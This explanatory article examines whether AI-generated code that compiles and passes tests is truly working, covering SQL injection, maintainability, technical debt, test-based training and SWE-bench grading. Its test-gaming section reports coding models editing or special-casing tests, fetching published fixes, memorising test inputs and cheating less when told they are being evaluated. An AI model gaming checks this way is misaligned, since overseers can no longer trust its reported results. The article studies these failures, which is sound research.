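# Does AI-generated code that compiles and passes its tests count as working code? Security, maintainability and technical debt

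## What it means for code to work

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes, usually from a description in ordinary English. The same models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers now mostly use them as coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them, run commands and repeat until the model marks the task as done. By April 2026, AI was generating about three quarters of Google's new code, which human engineers then reviewed. Cawley (2026) reports in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* that almost every software team now ships such code and that verification has not kept up.

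Some people barely check AI-generated code. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing it to a model and accepting the code without reading it closely. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, and described pasting error messages back to the model until they went away. Within months professional engineers were working this way on commercial products.

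Vibe coders judge that a program works by whether it seems to work when they run it. More careful teams also use automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected result. In both cases, most of what anyone knows about a new piece of generated code is that it compiles, runs and passes any tests it has. Whether that is enough to call the code "working" depends on how broadly the word is defined.

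### Eight checks

A piece of code can meet at least eight checks, listed here roughly in the order in which a team finds out the result:

1. It compiles: a machine can translate it into a form that it can run.
2. It runs without crashing.
3. It passes the tests that its author could see.
4. It passes hidden tests, which the model could not see while writing the code.
5. It resists attack by people who feed it hostile input.
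6. It is fast enough on the amount of data it will really meet.
7. It survives production, with real users and with machines that sometimes fail.
8. Somebody can change it later without undue effort or new faults.

Code can meet a later criterion on this list without meeting every earlier one, since slow code can be secure and tidy code can be wrong. But the later criteria take more time and effort to check. Compiling takes seconds and a test suite often takes minutes, while nobody can find out that quickly whether code will be easy to change next year. Compiling and testing are fast and need no human present, which is a large part of why AI companies can use the results to train models.

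A compiler checks syntax, the grammar of the programming language. In typed languages such as Java, it also checks types, so a program cannot multiply a date by a name. Except in a few specialised languages where compiling can amount to a proof, it does not check that the code does what it was meant to do. For example, a function called "largest" that returns the smallest number in a list will still compile. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, puts the share of model-generated code that compiles at close to 100%, so whether code compiles is now very little help in deciding which generated code to trust.

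Tests come closer to checking what people want, but only on the inputs somebody chose. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty lower-case letters, and a test suite for a function that accepts such strings might try five. The tester assumes that those five represent the rest. The standard benchmarks for coding models rely on the same assumption. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that they score programs against predefined test suites, and that a program can pass the suite while failing on other inputs. Hidden tests prevent a model from fitting its code to the answers, but they also cover only a selection of inputs.

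### One function, taken through the checks

The Python function below takes a database connection and a name, and returns the users who have that name.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The second line builds a query in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, by pasting the name between two quotation marks. Python accepts the code, and it runs. It returns Tom's row for `tom` and, correctly, an empty list for a name that is not in the table. Java's compiler would also check that the name is a string, but this would not help, because the input that breaks the function is a string too.

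Hidden tests with `alice` and `bob` would pass for the same reason `tom` did. A test with `O'Brien` would fail, because the apostrophe closes the quoted string early and the database cannot parse what follows. An ordinary test can therefore expose the flaw if the tester includes a name with an apostrophe.

An attacker will think of something worse. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit security organisation, uses the input `tom' or '1'='1`. Pasted into the function, it produces this query:

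```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since '1' equals '1' for every row, the database returns the identifier and email address of every user. This is SQL injection: text that should have been data has become part of the command. The cure is a parameterised query, which replaces the last two lines of the function with one:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
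```

Here the question mark is a placeholder for the name. The command is complete before the name is supplied, and the database treats anything supplied there as a value. Given the hostile input, it searches for a user whose name is that entire string and finds none. OWASP considers such queries simple to write and easier to understand than queries built by pasting in the input, so the safe version takes the programmer no extra effort.

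The faulty and corrected versions get the same score on the tests with `tom`, `alice` and `bob`. A team that relies on those tests has no reason to prefer either version, and a training process that rewards a model for passing them rewards both equally. The gap also occurs outside toy examples. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a comparison in which four models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw in question.

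The corrected version could still fail any of the three remaining checks. If the name column has no index, the database reads the whole table at every lookup, which is fast enough with ten test users but noticeably slow with ten million. In production, two customers may share a name, and a caller that takes the first row will sometimes write to the wrong person. The code may also be hard to change later. Suppose an agent writes a login page, a password reset and an administrator's screen over several weeks, and writes this query afresh each time. When the company decides to store first and last names separately, somebody has to find every copy. The tests pass throughout those weeks, and the duplication causes no trouble until the company makes that change.

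### Maintainability

ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, meaning that the product does what its users need. The others cover speed and use of resources, security, reliability, safety, maintainability, ease of use, and how well the product adapts to new conditions and works alongside other products. Tests mostly measure one part of functional suitability, functional correctness, which the standard defines as giving accurate results "when used by intended users". An attacker is not an intended user, so code can be correct in this sense and still let an attacker read the whole customer table.

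Maintainability, in the text of the standard that BIS (2024), the Indian standards body, republished, is the capability of a product to undergo modification "by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". It has five parts:

- modularity: a change to one component has limited effects on the others;
- reusability: the same code can serve in more than one system;
- analysability: maintainers can work out what a change will affect, or where a fault lies;
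- modifiability: maintainers can make the change without introducing defects or lowering quality;
- testability: somebody can design and run a test that shows whether the product meets a requirement.

The scattered copies of the lookup query do badly on analysability and modifiability, although each copy is short and readable by itself.

According to the standard's table of whom each characteristic affects, maintainability is also the only one of the nine that affects only the people who maintain the product. Users experience slowness and crashes directly, but they feel the effects of poor maintainability only later, when features arrive late or break something else, and by then the cause is hard to trace. The phrase "intended maintainers" also leaves open whether code that people find tangled counts as maintainable if agents maintain it and can change it safely.

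Not all nine characteristics can be seen in a short piece of source code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of techniques for improving generated code, keeps four: correctness, maintainability (together with readability), efficiency and security. It treats correctness as a control, sensibly, because a change that breaks a program does not improve it. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, compared what researchers study with what practitioners worry about. Of the 109 papers they reviewed, about 34% dealt with security and 17% with maintainability, whereas practitioners at two industry workshops put maintainability and readability first. They see this as a misalignment, though it is milder than these figures suggest, since a further 13% of the papers dealt with readability. The practitioners also warned that generated code may make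 technical debt build up faster.

### Technical debt

Technical debt is the future work that an expedient choice in code creates. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program that his team grew from a working prototype, rewriting the mature parts many times. He wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough of this can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham applied the metaphor even to code that works, granting that immature code "may work fine" and satisfy the customer completely.

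Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives a worked example. A new feature would take four days in a well-organised program, but takes six because the program's structure is confusing. The two extra days are the interest. Clearing up the structure would take five days, and that is the principal. For a single feature the clean-up is a loss, nine days against six. For three similar features it is a small gain, seventeen days against eighteen. In general, if the clean-up costs *P* and saves *i* on each later change, it pays once the number of changes *n* is large enough that

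*n* × *i* > *P*.

With Fowler's figures, that means from the third change onwards. Fowler adds that nobody can measure these quantities objectively in practice, and that estimates of them are poor.

The metaphor fails in some places that matter for generated code. A bank charges interest as time passes, but a team pays interest on code only when it has to change that code. An ugly module that nobody touches costs nothing, and Fowler's advice is to leave it alone, so some technical debt never falls due. (The advice does not carry over to security. The faulty lookup function may sit untouched for years, and it is an attacker, not the team, who picks the day on which it becomes expensive.)

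Programmers also often take on debt without knowing it, which borrowers of money rarely do. *Technical Debt Quadrant* (Fowler, 2009) separates deliberate debt, such as a shortcut to meet a release date, from inadvertent debt. Teams that are ignorant of good design take on inadvertent debt, but so do excellent teams, who may need a year on a project before they see what the design should have been. Fowler could find no parallel to this in finance. Someone who accepts a model's code without reading it is in a similar position, because they take on whatever debt it contains without deciding to.

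*Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (Nielsen, 2020) quotes passages from a 2009 video in which Cunningham rejects the idea that technical debt means a team may write code poorly now and do a good job later. He meant the debt to cover code that expressed a partial understanding of the problem as well as the team could, and the team repaid it by rewriting the code as its understanding grew. Repayment in this sense requires someone who has learned from the code, and with vibe coding there may be no such person.

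### The argument and the reply

Critics of AI-generated code combine these ideas into an argument that some of the time it saves has to be made up later. The argument has five premises, and evidence could support or weaken each one.

1. AI companies train and judge coding models largely by whether their code runs and passes tests.
2. Such tests let through a good deal of code that is insecure, slow, fragile or hard to change.
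3. Generated code therefore brings more of these faults into software than there would otherwise have been.
4. Reviewers miss many of the faults, which then stay in the codebase.
5. Living with the faults, or repairing them, uses up a substantial part of the time that the model saved.

The conclusion follows from the last three points alone. The first two explain why to expect the third, and why higher test scores alone would not fix the problem.

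In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) draw on interviews with people in software development, from junior developers to chief information officers, and compare using AI-generated code to "borrowing at a much higher interest rate". Their economic model predicts a brief rise in performance that technical debt outweighs in the long run, unless firms manage the debt as part of everyday work. They expect the worst results where inexperienced developers add generated code to old and tangled systems. Part of their explanation, that AI could not see the rest of the codebase, has become outdated since August 2025 because coding agents now search and read a project before they edit it. The five premises do not depend on that explanation.

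The strongest reply concerns the comparison in the third premise, since people write bad code too. Cunningham and Fowler were describing human teams, and SQL injection was common long before any model could write a query. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that technical debt costs the United States at least $2.4 trillion, and they trace the 2022 collapse of Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling, which grounded more than 16,900 flights, to debt that people had created. On this view, a list of flaws in generated code proves nothing without a comparison to what people would have written for the same task. Critics can answer that even at the same rate of faults per line, models will produce more faults if they write many more lines.

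Even very bad structure adds little or no later work to software that nobody will ever change. For a weekend project or a quick prototype, *n* in the inequality above is close to zero. Anderson and colleagues largely agree, and consider prototypes of new products relatively low-risk because early code will need major revision anyway. Much depends on how much generated software really is disposable, and how much begins as a prototype but ends up with customers.

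Better models could also make the debt easier to manage. If an agent can untangle a confusing module in an hour, *P* shrinks. If it can add a feature to tangled code almost as quickly as to clean code, *i* shrinks as well, and debt that looked reckless in 2025 may turn out to have been sensible. One developer whom Anderson and colleagues interviewed expected AI to reduce technical debt rapidly, and the bank Morgan Stanley has been trying an in-house AI tool on its legacy code. Somebody, or some agent, still has to notice that a repair is due. Faster repair also helps less with a flaw like the one in the lookup function, where the fix takes a minute but cannot bring back a customer list that someone has already copied.

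## What coding models are trained to optimise

The critics' first premise is that AI companies train and judge coding models largely by whether their code runs and passes tests. Outsiders can check this only in part, because companies keep most of the details secret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes the training data in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. More detailed papers from other laboratories give a fair picture of the two training stages that matter most for code. In the first, which is long, the model learns to predict text. In the later one, it attempts tasks and a program scores the results.

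### Predicting public code

In the first stage, pretraining, the model has to predict each token of a text (a word, part of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

*L* = −average of log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens).

The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to whatever the author wrote. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write safer code, notes that open coding models such as Code Llama and StarCoder2 were trained mostly this way, on large collections of code.

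Nothing in the formula depends on the quality of the code. Suppose that seven in ten lookup functions in the training data paste the name straight into the database query, as the faulty `find_user` did. A model that predicts this data well will give pasting a probability of about 70%, unless the surrounding code makes it more or less likely. The model will also learn parameterised queries, careful error handling and sensible names, roughly in proportion to how often programmers use them.

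*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports direct signs of such copying. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, the researchers removed the vulnerable code from the project and had coding agents without network access rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each of six models. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced more word-for-word copies than any other model. Memory does not account for every failure, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote its own code but left large gaps in basic defences.

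*Beyond Passing Tests* describes an older experiment that points the same way. Asare and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in situations where programmers had once introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the original flaw more often than it wrote the fix, although it repeated such flaws less reliably than human programmers do.

### Rewarding code that passes

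Models trained only on prediction write fluent code that often fails strict tests. Reinforcement learning from tests addresses this by running tests on the model's attempts at a task and making the successful attempts more probable. CodeRL (2022) was an early example. The approach is now routine, and the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) covers more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software from 2018 to 2025.

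In its simplest form the reward is

*r* = 1 if the code builds and every test passes, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this reward in a couple of dozen lines of Python. The function saves the model's code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass within three seconds and 0.0 otherwise. The time limit is the only part of the reward that relates to quality beyond correctness, and nearly any program will meet it on small test inputs.

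Alibaba's Qwen Team describes an industrial version in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team collects accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that fixed a reported problem. It separates each one into the fix and its tests, then restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets the problem description and earns the reward if its own fix passes the tests. To check that the tests are usable, the team confirms that they fail on the old code and pass on the original fix. An agent's fix could pass these tests and still duplicate half a module.

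The Qwen Team writes that the vast majority of agent training relies on checks of this kind, and that a pass or fail from a test suite is widely considered the most reliable reward for such tasks. The team acknowledges in the same paper that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Companies also judge finished models largely by tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark of repairs to real projects.

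### Four attempts at one function

A reward of 1 or 0 still has to become an instruction to adjust the model. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) combines with a reward for avoiding vulnerabilities. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

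*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Take four attempts at the lookup function, with tests that search for `tom`, `alice` and `bob`:

| Attempt | *r* | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the name into the query | 1 | +1 |
| Uses a parameterised query | 1 | +1 |
| Misspells a column name and crashes | 0 | −1 |
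| Returns every user in the table | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training reinforces the first two attempts equally, although only the second is secure.

Rewarding both kinds of query equally does not undo what the model learned in pretraining. If the model starts out pasting the name into the query three times as often as it uses a placeholder, about three quarters of the successful attempts that training reinforces will be pasted queries. If all four attempts in a group pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if the attempts differ in quality.

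If the test suite also searches for `O'Brien`, the pasted query fails and the rewards become 0, 1, 0, 0. The mean is now 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the parameterised query has an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three attempts have about −0.58. Reinforcement learning from tests can therefore teach a model to write secure code if the tests include one that the insecure version fails.

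### Test gaming

A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. This is test gaming, the coding form of reward hacking. The crudest way is to edit or delete the failing test. A model can also special-case the test by writing code that checks for the tested input and returns the expected answer. An agent with internet access may download the published fix.

Gaming is hard to count because gamed and honest solutions both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets round this by altering tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A correct function fails that test, so a model can pass it only by cheating, such as by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7.

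GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks altered to have one wrong expected value, and on 54% of those altered to have two contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one altered value, it cheated on only 2.9%. In all three cases, a strict prompt told the model not to modify the tests and to stop if it found one that was wrong. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time with the strict prompt and 92% with a looser one, so a model's cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks.

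*ImpossibleBench* measured finished models, so it cannot show that training on tests made them cheat. The Qwen Team came closer to testing this by comparing two training runs of one model. In one run, a monitor read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a shortcut, such as opening the original pull request. The other run had no monitor. The percentages below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

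| Share of attempts that | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| pass without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| pass with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| pass in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

On test results alone, the model from the unmonitored run was nearly 8 points ahead, but it was 20 points behind when only passes without a flagged shortcut were counted. *The Verification Horizon* reports that these legitimate passes fell sharply late in the unmonitored run, while the overall pass rate could keep rising. The same monitor was used to shape the training and to flag shortcuts, so passes that used a shortcut it missed were counted as legitimate, and the true gap may be smaller. The result is still good evidence that rewarding a model for passing tests can lead it to game them.

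Laboratories now treat this as a routine problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that obtained the published fix for a bug and used it to build a patch that passed the tests. Its remedies include removing leaked solutions from the training environments and auditing attempts throughout training. Anthropic screened its own training for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. It flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the coding environments that its recent models shared. On a large family of coding tasks, such attempts earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. If those figures are right, recent Claude models often try to cheat in training but are seldom rewarded for it.

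Reward hacking rates have also fallen outside training, but by less. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

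In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) found cheating rates of about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with tempting loopholes. In one task, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these quick results tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

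On larger projects, it is harder to distinguish gaming the tests from ordinary failure. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercised a single feature, and then ran hidden tests that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. Others showed no sign of intending to cheat, but built features that worked separately and failed together, which would also leave the customer with a broken product.

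### Rewards for other qualities

Training also uses signals other than tests. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between model responses, and after pretraining it trains the model further to align its behaviour with a written constitution. The system card does not explain how much either affects the structure of the code. The survey of reward design lists efficiency, security and readability among the goals that a reward can encode, so training is not technically limited to tests.

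The Qwen Team gives the most detailed account of other rewards in use. Code for a web page can run without errors and still produce a page that looks terrible, so a second model grades each page against a checklist of about 26 items. About 38% of the items concern function and 19% content, while most of the rest cover appearance, layout and ease of use. Only 7% are classed as "technical". The checklist goes well beyond passing tests, but it mostly adds things a visitor to the page would notice and includes little that a later maintainer would need.

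The team also trains on feedback from people. It collected about 125,000 working sessions between its company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model classify each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Of the rejections, 57% concerned errors in execution and another 21% misunderstandings of the request. Experienced engineers also object to ugly code, so their replies could carry information about maintainability, but engineers in the middle of a task mostly complain that something does not work, which tests also measure.

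*Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, publishes the weights of its quality rubric. A model grades each attempt on seven points. One point, whether the fix is minimal and deals with the root cause, carries 15% of the weight. The other six cover how well the agent tested its own work and carry 85%. Better self-testing should catch more bugs, but the rubric still largely rewards verifying the code's behaviour.

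Models can also learn to game rewards for quality. When the Qwen Team's grading model saw only source code and screenshots, the model in training learned to raise its score by writing increasingly long styling and script code. The team fixed this with a judge that operates the page in a browser. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the same weakness across the research literature, including models that learned to produce trivial code because it contains little for an automatic checker to flag. Only 70 of the 628 studies in that review measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) warns that a reward for one property does not directly establish improvement in another. This applies to readability scores as much as to test suites.

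The first premise therefore holds if it is qualified with "largely", at least for the laboratories that describe their methods. Models trained to repair existing software are still rewarded mainly for passing tests, and many of the published additions check more thoroughly whether the product works or whether the agent cheated.

### Does training on tests explain insecure code?

Wu and colleagues suggest only tentatively that this training causes the faults critics complain of. The best agent in their benchmark wrote code that was both correct and secure on about 25% of tasks, which they say "could be a consequence" of the field's focus on training agents to pass tests. They did not test the idea. Doing so would mean training two copies of one pretrained model, one with test rewards and one without, and comparing the security of their code.

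Some evidence goes against the strongest version of the claim. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs in scenarios chosen for their security risk, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. Copilot then ran on a model that had learned to code by predicting public code, so the weakness came before reinforcement learning from tests was common. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared thirteen current models and found that security and maintainability improve as models become more capable, although efficiency does not. If test rewards were steadily making code less secure or harder to maintain, these qualities would be more likely to decline. But capable models differ from weak ones in many ways besides their rewards, so this comparison cannot establish what effect test rewards have.

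The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models pick up insecure habits in pretraining and that rewarding them for passing tests does little to remove those habits when the insecure code also passes. However, this later training may itself add excess length. The same review cites work showing that human-preference training tends to favour longer responses, and that group relative policy optimisation has a separate bias towards length. Neither finding comes from a study of code quality, so the link to bloated code is plausible but unproven.

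## What passing the tests leaves unchecked

The critics' second premise is that tests let through a good deal of code that is insecure, slow, fragile or hard to change. More basically, tests can let through code that does not do what somebody asked for. Researchers have studied this most closely on SWE-bench, because it takes its tasks from real projects and AI companies have long advertised their scores on it. The Qwen Team builds its training tasks in much the same way, so weaknesses in SWE-bench's grading probably affect training too.

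### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task starts from a merged pull request that fixed a reported issue in an open-source project and also changed the project's tests. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code, and two sets of hidden tests grade it:

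- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the project's own fix is in place. They check the requested change.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix. They check that existing behaviour still works.

A patch solves the task only if it passes every test in both sets. The project's own fix, called the gold patch, always passes them all.

The developers who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every way someone else might get it wrong. The grader also runs only the test files the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass and still break something elsewhere in the project.

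Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give a small example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a change in how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. Django was to hand over the password in an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. One agent's patch did this, in essence:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
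```

The gold patch differs in one place:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Environment variables have to be strings, and `str()` converts a password stored as a number, such as 123456. The test for the new behaviour uses the password `secret`, which is already a string, and no other test uses a number, so both versions pass. With 123456, the agent's version crashes when Django tries to start the database program. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and passed.

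The issue, at least as summarised, never mentions numeric passwords, so whether the missing `str()` is a bug or an unstated requirement is a matter of judgement. Similar doubts affect many attempts to count wrong patches.

### How often wrong patches pass

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents that led the SWE-bench Verified rankings at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for lines near each change that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (nearly 20%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, which typically handled the main case but missed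 unusual ones.

Extra tests can be too strict as well. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the gold patch, and the researchers had to revise them. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15%.

Earlier estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one of about 13%, from a manual analysis of 251 patches by a GPT-4 agent, and one of 7.8%, from three later systems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the lower figure to PatchDiff, a study that ran each project's full set of developer tests on 877 passing patches, 68 of which failed. PatchDiff also compared each patch's behaviour with the gold patch's on newly generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the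 other 51. A range of 8% to 20% seems fair for agents up to the end of 2025, and much of its width comes from cases where nobody had specified what the code should do.

Benchmarks come with tests, but most users want a feature that nobody has yet written a test for. The agent often writes the test itself, and if it misreads the request, the same mistake can end up in both the code and the test. In an experiment on 449 tasks described by Wu, Feng and colleagues, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 58 of the 176 GPT-4o patches. Letting the models revise their patches against the model-written tests produced 8 more Claude patches and 9 more GPT-4o patches that passed both sets of tests, but also 14 and 13 more, respectively, that passed only the model-written ones. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

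An agent's own test may not meet the fail-to-pass standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the tests accompanying 17 of 28 merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests cannot show that a fix did anything. People make similar mistakes. An older study cited by Wu, Feng and colleagues found that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they could see but failed others.

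### METR's maintainer study

A project's maintainers may send back a patch that does everything the issue asks. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a direct measurement of how often this happens. It recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

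METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. It mixed in 47 gold patches and said only that people had written some of the submissions. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they normally would, with two differences. They had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that run on every submission, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might recognise an old patch from the project or guess from the style that a model had written a new one.

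The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their projects had merged every one of them the first time. Reviewers often disagree to this extent. In an experiment that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 62%. METR therefore treats 68% as the best score that a patch-writer could expect, and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is

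34% / 68% = 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores. Without it the gap was 34.9 points. The underlying averages follow from the two gaps. If *g* is the average automated score and *m* the average merge rate, then *g* − *m* = 34.9 and *g* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives roughly these figures:

| | Automated score | Merge rate | Gap |
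|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

On these averages, maintainers would reject about four in ten passing patches even after the adjustment. METR puts the share at "roughly half". The share depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. If maintainers recognised some of the gold patches and approved them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjusted merge rates are too low.

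METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of gold patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their automated scores. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is hard to tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

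The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, which covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code. The most serious was core functionality failure, meaning that the patch had bugs or did not resolve the issue despite passing the tests.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Better tests could in principle catch the core failures, but they would do little about the quality complaints, because a verbose patch can still behave correctly.

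METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The study also covers only one benchmark and one agent set-up, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

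The study's evidence is too weak to show that the gap between automated scores and merge rates is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Tests that reject valid code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on a small sample and found that a valid patch had failed the tests in one of 27 tasks. Two audits by OpenAI suggest that this is more common among tasks that models often fail.

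OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 tasks and kept 500. On 23 February 2026 it withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never uses that name, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features missing from the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one of them.

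The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because its model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% in June 2025.

Flaws like these ought to limit the score of a model that works only from the task description. Yet the leading system scored 97%, failing only about 15 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the project's conventions. Another likely explanation is that it remembered tasks or fixes from its training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall specific tasks and fixes, in places word for word, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

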